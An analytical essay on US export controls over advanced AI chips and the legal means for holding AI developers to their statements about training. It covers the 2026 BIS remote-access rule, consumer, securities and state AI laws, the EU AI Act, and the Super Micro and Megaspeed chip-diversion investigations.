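BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, leaving companies to work out which older controls still applied. On 31 May 2026, it confirmed that one of those controls still required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in restricted countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that the same guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

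The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, along with its data-centre authorisation, on 19 November 2026, when it published "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". "Addressing Remote Access" is intended to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that companies from restricted countries had been doing this in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

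An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for restricted-country companies. This includes computing power rented through intermediaries, and customers from unrestricted countries that train models for restricted-country companies or supply models to them. The exporter therefore has to learn something about the data centre's customers.

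The exporter's records of the data centre's customer checks must show whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight points out that including control makes the test broader than share ownership.

The rule also requires a licence to export the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. (Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.) In those five countries, US-headquartered recipients are exempt if the exporter reports to BIS each month. According to the National Law Review, the report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

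These reports would be a useful start for compute accounting, since BIS could add up the TPP delivered to each recipient. But they cover only the exempt shipments and don't show how the recipient used the chips.

For foundries, the rule narrows the attestation routes that BIS created in January 2025. A transistor count from the foundry or an approved packaging company no longer suffices if the designer or its ultimate parent is located in one of the five newly controlled countries or certain others of concern. Instead, the designer itself generally has to be approved or authorized. BIS seems to have concluded that even an honest count is not enough for some customers.

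### How much is 12 million TPP?

Dividing 12 million by 16 converts this capacity to 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. An H100 performs 989 trillion of these operations per second, so the capacity equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate of 750 from the news site TechCrunch.

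A run on these chips at 40% of their peak speed would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in

10²⁵ ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 386 days. Even at full peak speed it would take 154 days. So a restricted-country company could rent just under the limit for a little over a year and train a model large enough to notify in Europe, without anyone needing a licence under this part of the rule. By then competitors would probably have trained much larger ones.

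The limit is nonetheless fairly strict. The AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception let exporters send each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. The exception counted chips shipped, though, while the new limit counts computing power that restricted companies can use.

A company could try to stay below the limit by renting from several data centres. The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads so that they work as a single pool. That should stop an operator from avoiding the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings. It is less clear whether the rule covers a customer that rents 750 chips from each of seven unrelated operators and connects them over the internet, which is another form of structuring. Together, the chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 56 days. Even if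 the sites legally counted as linked, no single operator or supplier would see the whole run.

An older control may cover some smaller rentals. BIS maintains that exporters already needed a licence if a company from a restricted country was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its total computing power. A company renting 600 chips at a 1,000-chip site would count as the main user while staying below 12 million TPP.

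### When a refusal counts as evidence

The November licence requirement applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a seller can't escape the requirement by choosing not to ask about the use.

The November rule goes further by specifying what the seller must ask. Suppose a data centre in Norway orders 4,000 H100s. The seller must learn enough about the data centre's customer checks to determine whether restricted-country companies are among the users. If the data centre names its customers and shows that it has examined their ownership, the seller records this and can ship. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the seller may be unable to meet this requirement.

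Lawyers describe that problem in different ways. Holland & Knight reads the rule as presuming that the seller knows of a prohibited use, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this "presumptive knowledge". The National Law Review describes the refusal as a red flag that the seller must resolve before proceeding. Katten combines the two readings and says the seller is presumed to know unless it resolves the red flag first.

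Katten's reading is probably right, because it explains both of the others and matches how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats red flags elsewhere. Under the standard practice BIS describes in its January 2025 rule, the exporter investigates a red flag and, if it can't resolve it, asks BIS for an opinion or applies for a licence. Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1) decides the matter, and a company with a refusal on file should have a lawyer read that note before relying on anyone's summary.

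The readings have the same result for a seller that ships without asking again, but they differ for one that looks for the answer elsewhere. If the Norwegian data centre refuses to answer, but public company registers show that all its large customers are European, the seller may have resolved the refusal as a red flag. It would still need a licence if the refusal created a presumption that only the data centre's own answer could displace.

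A data centre that refuses to answer may have promised its customers confidentiality or kept poor records, so its refusal may be weak evidence about what it is doing. The presumption makes more sense as a way of deciding who bears the consequences when the facts are unknown. The data centre can find out who its customers are more easily than anyone else can, and refusing to answer now puts its supply of chips at risk. Cloud providers in Europe, by contrast, can refuse a developer's request for usage data without legal consequences.

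Suppliers can press data centres most effectively before delivery, because once the chips are installed they have little leverage beyond future orders. The rule therefore makes the operator responsible for getting BIS's authorisation if it later begins a prohibited rental. BIS can also notify a company directly that it needs a licence for particular items or customers, and that requirement then applies regardless of what the company knew.

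### May BIS regulate a rental?

BIS used to advise cloud companies that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale quotes this advice and doubts whether BIS has statutory authority for all of the new rule. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to foreign adversaries' use of chips through cloud services. The bill had not become law when WilmerHale's article was published on 18 November 2026.

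BIS can argue that it is still regulating hardware. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, and it has long required licences for goods destined for a forbidden use. The Vanguard USA quotes BIS as calling the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". An agency that asks Congress for a clearer power may also already have that power.

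This defence is much stronger for new shipments, where a seller actually exports a chip, than for chips already in place. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same rack and belong to the same company. A data centre that already provides "significant" computing power to restricted-country companies must also get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. If a court struck down the requirements for chips already in place but kept the rest of the rule, exporters would still need to question data centres before shipping, but the answers would be binding only on the day of delivery.

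### What companies object to

BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the rule may change. Law firms that advise the industry have already raised several problems with it.

The broadest complaint is about the new compliance burden, which Holland & Knight expects to be significant across the supply chain. WilmerHale observes that suppliers will need to look into customers they are only distantly connected to. Companies commenting on the earlier rules had asked for more detailed guidance on how to check a chip, and in January 2025 BIS responded with a transistor count that a foundry can calculate. The standard of "sufficient information" about a data centre's customers leaves far more to judgement than that count does.

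Israel is not among the places whose chip designers can be authorized, so Holland & Knight expects Israeli companies without approved status to face immediate disruption, even if their attestations are good.

In its explanation of the rule, BIS also states that the older control always covered exports on behalf of restricted-country companies, including companies that were a data centre's main remote user. It advises companies that violated this control to disclose the violation voluntarily. A company that read the old wording more narrowly, a reading supported by BIS's advice about cloud computing, must now decide whether to report itself.

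Katten found that the rule and BIS's explanation of it conflict on systems that recommend products or content to users. The rule exempts computing power used only for these systems if the exporter files a report with BIS. But BIS wrote in its explanation that data centres serving these systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

### How little the rules cover about training

None of the certifications in these rules requires anyone to state how many FLOP a training run used, what data went into it, or whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities. The 12 million TPP limit applies to capacity, so 800 rented chips count the same whether they are training a model, answering users' questions or sitting idle. The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to regulating training because it controlled exports of the weights (trained parameters) of some closed models, depending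 partly on how much computation was used to train them. BIS removed that control along with the rest of the rule.

The January 2026 rule has the most direct condition on training. If the buyer in China rents out its chips, the applicant must verify that neither the buyer nor its users will transfer weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. The buyer and its users must also not give military or blacklisted users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. Both conditions restrict who receives the model, not what the developer trains. A cloud provider usually can't see a customer's weights, so the American exporter will be passing on a customer's promise that it received through the provider.

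Only the November exemption for recommendation systems depends on the kind of work being done. It applies only if the data centre provides the computing power "exclusively" for those systems, so relying on it means making a completeness claim. The exporter's report to BIS must list the customer, the TPP provided and the checks the exporter made. Those facts can show that the customer runs an online shop, but not that it never used the chips to train a chatbot.

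Companies may use their own contracts to ask customers about training. Katten recommends that data centres have customers state what they will use the chips for, including any model training. It also recommends that contracts ban use or resale by companies from restricted countries, and give the data centre the right to audit the customer and to suspend or end the service.

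## When can a false or broken promise about AI training be punished?

If a customer breaks a contract clause about training, only the data centre that signed the contract can hold the customer liable. But developers make most of their statements about training outside contracts, in blog posts, safety policies and joint declarations. How courts treat these statements depends on whether they are pledges or claims of fact.

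A company can usually withdraw a pledge about the future, such as "We will not train a more capable model until our safeguards are ready." But it may break the law if it makes a false statement of fact, such as "We trained this model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP", even if nobody obliged it to say anything. A company that makes a pledge it has already decided to break also misstates a fact, its present intention, but this is hard to prove without internal messages or a witness.

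### A pledge withdrawn

In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it committed to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

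Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It took a similar position in October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the registration document a company needs before selling shares to the public. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as accepting outside evaluators inside the company but insisting that any slowdown be industry-wide. The argument is serious, but it also applied in 2023, and a pledge that lapses when competitors catch up gives little assurance when people most want it.

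Anthropic announced the change openly, so it would be hard to call it deceptive. The result might differ if a company changed its terms after customers had already given something up in return. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, brought a case against Gateway Learning. The company had promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out data it had already collected. By contrast, few people can claim to have given Anthropic anything in return for a promise to pause.

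### Who can sue over a false statement?

Lawyers most often mention consumer-protection law. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that, under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the FTC can act against a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material to the consumer's decision. The FTC need not prove that the company meant to deceive. Courts also apply this test to half-truths, according to Mondaq's *Caught In The Middle*. A developer could therefore mislead customers by publishing the computation used in the first stage of training as though it were the total.

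It would be harder to show that the number mattered to customers. A person who pays for a chatbot probably doesn't care whether its training used 9 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Customers care much more about whether a company trains on their files. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. The company had to delete the models it had built from those photos. A business customer that chose a developer for its safety record might care about a false claim that an outside auditor had checked the training run.

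Only the FTC can sue under the FTC Act. It usually can't collect a fine for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates it. Many states have their own consumer laws, and some let customers sue. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court let a resident sue Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike was addressing potential customers about its own operations. A developer's published account of how it trains a model looks similar. But since California voters changed the law in 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property.

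Whether the FTC would bring such a case also depends on its priorities. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, a company whose software could write fake customer reviews, partly because the order burdened AI innovation. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the agency is now less interested in what AI products could help people do, but still pursues companies that lie about their own products. Holland & Knight describe much the same division. The FTC has also proposed treating an AI company's implied promise of accuracy as something consumers rely on. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) calls this theory "fairly aggressive". If the FTC takes this view of implied promises, it should find it easy to treat an explicit statement about training the same way.

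Securities law protects investors, to whom a false statement about training may matter much more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue over a material misstatement in connection with buying or selling securities. To prove fraud under its main rule, the SEC must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Investors can sue too, but they must also show that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss. The rule covers both listed companies and private companies that sell shares to investors.

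A public share offering makes suing easier. People who bought the registered shares can sue over a material falsehood in the registration document without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The usual legal protection for companies' forecasts doesn't cover an initial public offering. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says that nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing describes risks, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company does not guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. An investor who has read these warnings can hardly claim that Anthropic promised safe models. But warnings don't excuse a false statement of fact, and courts have found that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened.

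Contract law covers broken pledges as well as false statements of fact. The other party to the contract can sue, and sometimes so can a third party the contract was meant to benefit. Whoever sues must show that the developer made a binding promise and broke it, and usually that they suffered a loss. A hospital buying an AI service could require the developer to have an annual audit or to report how much computation it used in training. If the developer later changed its policy, the contract would still bind it. Such a clause is probably the simplest way to make a pledge enforceable, but only buyers with enough bargaining power can get one.

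Lying to the US government can be a crime, even when the person volunteered the information. Prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly and wilfully made a false statement, that it concerned a matter within the government's jurisdiction, and that it was material, meaning capable of influencing an official decision. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. Only the government can prosecute, but if the lie helps a company obtain federal money, the False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

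In each of these routes, the claimant has to find out that the statement was false. That is difficult when the statement is about the total computing power used in training, because the developer holds most of the records and a cloud provider may hold the rest. Courts can order a company to hand over its records once a lawsuit is under way, but a claimant needs some evidence to reach that stage.

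### What the White House accord promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", his administration's new term for AI. The executives were the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

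The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page document. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models don't hack into systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" also assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

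The accord has no provision for companies to report how many chips they have, how much computation they used, or whether they trained anything they didn't disclose. It also assigns no duties to compute providers as such, although Google, which signed as a developer, also runs a cloud business. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

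Nobody can sue a company simply for failing to follow the accord. President Trump called the document "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It sets no penalties and assigns no agency to enforce it. Unlike in a normal contract, the companies receive nothing from the government in exchange. A court would also struggle to identify a breach, because the accord doesn't define a "robust" control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, which implies that the signatories knew they were not doing so.

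The government and the companies later made the commitments more specific. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December 2026 to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. These dates let outsiders tell whether a company is late, but being late is still not unlawful.

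Some lawyers think the accord has indirect legal force. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argued in 2023 that the FTC could enforce an earlier set of White House commitments. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* repeats the idea for the new accord and sees it as an enforcement method the government has secured for itself. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) warns signatories that regulators and private parties could sue them for deceptive practices, and that the SEC could act if a public company's departure from its commitment amounts to a material misrepresentation.

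They are probably right about false statements and too optimistic about broken promises. Suppose a signatory hires no auditor and says so. It has broken its promise to the other signatories, but it hasn't deceived its customers. If it instead tells customers that an independent auditor has approved its controls, and no auditor has, the FTC has an ordinary deception case. If it tells the White House the same thing, a prosecutor might have a false-statement case, though the company could argue that the accord was voluntary and so involved no official decision that the lie could influence. A company that has fallen behind on its commitments is therefore safest keeping quiet or speaking vaguely, and the accord doesn't prevent either.

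The companies also choose their own auditors. Cato counts this as an advantage because it avoids government licensing. But a company can also hire an auditor with a narrow brief and then truthfully announce that it has been audited. The law is better at punishing a false claim of an audit than at making a company get a good one.

### When the US required reports

For about fifteen months, the US government required developers to report large training runs to the Department of Commerce. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

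The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second at one site with fast internal links, or about 101,000 H100 chips. In principle, Commerce could have compared the two sets of reports and asked what the large clusters were doing when nobody had declared a run. But the comparison would have missed a lot, because a cluster of 40,000 H100s, well below the hardware threshold, can complete 10²⁶ operations in about 73 days at 40% utilisation.

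Developers began sending reports in early 2024. That September, BIS, part of Commerce, proposed a rule to make the system permanent. The rule would have required companies to tell BIS every quarter about reportable training or clusters that they had or planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

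A voluntary scheme has partly replaced the old order, which required reports during training. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit some frontier models for review before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) overstates the similarity in calling this "a full circle". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the new order.

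### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a binding law based on developers' own promises. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a publicly archived copy of the law, these developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally.

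The duty to comply lets the state punish a developer for breaking a pledge in its framework. If the framework says that an outside team will test each model before release, skipping the test is a violation. SB 53 makes it harder to break a promise secretly, but a developer can still withdraw one fairly easily by changing its framework, which doesn't require California's approval. The developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company could drop a commitment to pause, carry on training and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

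SB 53 also bars frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. This rule is much more direct than the FTC's because California doesn't have to show that the statement affected anyone's purchase.

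The law covers lies about computation less clearly. Developers must publish details about each new model such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training FLOP. A false total might count as a statement about catastrophic risk if the developer used it to argue that the model was too small to be dangerous. More seriously, a developer that understates its total can make the law appear not to apply at all. California seems aware of this problem, since from 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year and consider whether people other than the developer can verify them.

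Under SB 53, large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue to collect it, according to PolicyRisk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that legislators first proposed a maximum of $10 million. thezvi gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so bad publicity would probably deter it more than the penalty. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, which may help the Attorney General learn of violations that don't appear in any document.

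New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days. The New York Attorney General can seek penalties for violations, including false statements, of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

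California has also legislated on AI auditors and certifiers. SB 813, signed in September 2026, began as a proposal for private certifying bodies supervised by the Attorney General. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an early version in which each body would check that its own board and funding were independent of the industry, and would withdraw certification from models that didn't meet its requirements. Each body's designation would expire after three years. The 2025 version of AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a state register. A register would make auditors easier to identify, but enrolment wouldn't show that an auditor had seen all of a company's training.

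The Trump administration's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules about the outputs of AI models. Moriarty finds that the FTC's answer gives no substantial argument that it does. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure and doesn't require developers to alter their models' answers, so the override argument seems a weak basis for challenging it.

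### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act covers smaller models than the state laws do, since its notification duty starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, and it gives the European Commission investigative powers that California lacks. (The Act calls developers "providers", but this doesn't mean cloud companies.) The Commission can require a developer to provide technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through the developer's interface or to the source code.

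A developer can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether deliberately or negligently, and for refusing to answer or blocking an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company that earned $16.8 billion in each quarter of a year, that would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine and cancel, reduce or increase it.

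The Act also lets the Commission make a voluntary promise binding. If a developer offers measures to reduce a serious risk that the Commission has found evidence of, the Commission can adopt those commitments in a formal decision. The developer can't then withdraw them by publishing a new policy.

The Commission sent requests for information in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. A request helps even if the Commission has no independent evidence yet, because it makes the developer commit to a specific answer that a whistleblower or later evaluation could contradict. However, developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, so some older models are not fully covered yet.

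### Who carries the duties?

| Duty | Rule | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | California SB 53 | Large developers |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | California SB 53 | All frontier developers, though the penalty covers only large ones |
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers |
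| Have an independent audit every year | Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Developers |
| Notify models above 10²⁵ FLOP, answer information requests and allow evaluations | EU AI Act | Developers |
| Report training above 10²⁶ operations | Executive Order 14110, revoked | Developers |
| Report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second | Executive Order 14110, revoked | Whoever held the cluster, including compute providers |
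| Report foreign customers' large training runs | Executive Order 14110, revoked before a final rule | Cloud providers |

President Trump revoked the only duties in the table that fell on compute providers. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Export rules require suppliers and data centres to ask who their customers are, but not what those customers trained.

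## What happened when inspectors went to count the chips?

The location of a chip should be the easiest part of an export certificate to check, because an inspector can visit the building. US officials do this through end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that the location and holder of the goods match the paperwork. Manufacturers also send auditors to their customers. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say a customer's warehouse held replicas when the auditors came. In the Megaspeed case, US officials visited the company in June 2025, and 17 months later investigators were still trying to find out who had ended up with its chips.

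### Replicas in the warehouse

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker. The account below comes from the prosecutors and has not been tested at trial.

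According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants directed executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers from Super Micro and helped prepare false documents presenting that company as the end user. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 and sent large quantities of them to China. Prosecutors give a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China. The $2.5 billion is the Justice Department's figure for the company's purchases, though some news reports treat it as the amount diverted.

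As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to the indictment summary in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang helped the customer manage the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

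Super Micro audited the customer in August 2025. Prosecutors say that by then the real servers had already gone to China and the defendants had put non-working replicas in their place. The defendants allegedly used thousands of replicas across the scheme. Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again at a warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. The US Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say whether it worked. It says surveillance cameras filmed the preparations.

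If this account is true, the August audit had much of what a regulator would ask for, since people from outside the customer's company went to the site to check the goods. But Super Micro's management controlled how independent the audit could be. A compliance team can delay a shipment, but it will struggle to overrule a co-founder who sits on the board and wants the sale.

### Where the prosecution stands

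Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that he admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to defraud the United States. The details of his plea agreement remain undisclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. His sentencing is due in September 2027.

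Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to begin on 2 November 2026, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports a delay until March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges and had still not appeared in court when Sun entered his plea.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the three men had deceived the company too, and it cut ties with them. In August 2026, after a review led by its independent directors, Super Micro said its current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. The word "current" excludes Liaw, who was a senior vice president until prosecutors charged him.

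Sun's plea makes it very likely that a scheme of this kind existed, but it doesn't prove what Liaw or Chang knew, or that every detail in the indictment is right.

### What should visitors have found at Megaspeed?

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that rents out Nvidia chips. It began as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and took its present name in March 2023. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports from the company's business filings that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. Yet its 2024 cash-flow statement shows only $844,555 used for investing activities. Leases or supplier credit could explain how the company added so many assets with so little cash, but an investigator would want to know who paid for the machines.

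Bloomberg calculated that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Megaspeed nhập ít nhất 4,6 tỷ USD thiết bị Nvidia* traces the figure to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data and gives an estimate of about 136,000 chips, more than half of them from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation. Megaspeed completed most of the purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the US was due to start requiring licences for AI chips sent to Southeast Asia. The timing does not show whether Megaspeed was smuggling, since an honest cloud company would also have hurried to beat the deadline.

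The customs data therefore give a rough idea of how many chips a visitor should have been able to find. Megaspeed said in a statement first issued in December 2025 that inspections and reviews by US authorities, Malaysian authorities and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. Nvidia has also said it had no evidence of anyone smuggling its chips into China.

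Both statements could be true even if many of the chips were missing. A visitor who saw 5,000 working chips at one data centre could truthfully report no evidence of smuggling without having seen the other 131,000. A report of "no evidence" doesn't include the details an outsider would need to compare the visit with the import records: which sites the visitors went to, how many chips they saw, and whether the serial numbers matched those Nvidia had sold.

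Nvidia was also a poor choice of checker because it had sold the chips. In November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed. US authorities suspect her of being a Chinese spy, which China denies. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a robust effort to prevent leakage. Nvidia says it has since formed a committee to oversee export controls.

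Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before. In May 2025 US investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed*. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the US government's statement doesn't explain Nvidia's reasons. A supplier may drop a customer because it has found a problem, or just because the customer is under investigation.

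### Two governments and no charges

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity. Its officials carried out their end-use check on 24 June 2025, with Alice Huang present. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang* (2026), describes the check as voluntary, which suggests that Megaspeed could have refused it. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation but had announced no charges against Megaspeed by late November 2026.

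Singapore's police and customs had begun their own inquiry in February 2025. They suspected false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and wanted to know whether someone had then moved the servers to a third country. The ministry says police couldn't rely on the companies' declarations alone, so they asked for records from the US and the destination countries. They particularly wanted information from Super Micro, a server supplier, and complained that it gave limited cooperation. Super Micro says it was responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November 2026 that his government had not received all the information it had asked the US for.

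Investigators even had trouble establishing who ran the company. According to corporate records, Alice Huang stepped down as director in November 2023. But US officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she officially left that August. In February 2026 Singapore's police decided they had too little evidence to show that she had committed an offence over the declarations. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, so they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. A supplier that relied on the company register for its know-your-customer check would have been wrong about who was in charge.

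The register is not much more reliable about Megaspeed's parent company, Swiftdata. When a Straits Times reporter visited Swiftdata's registered address, the co-founder of an interior design firm said his business had occupied the unit for more than four years and that he had never heard of Swiftdata.

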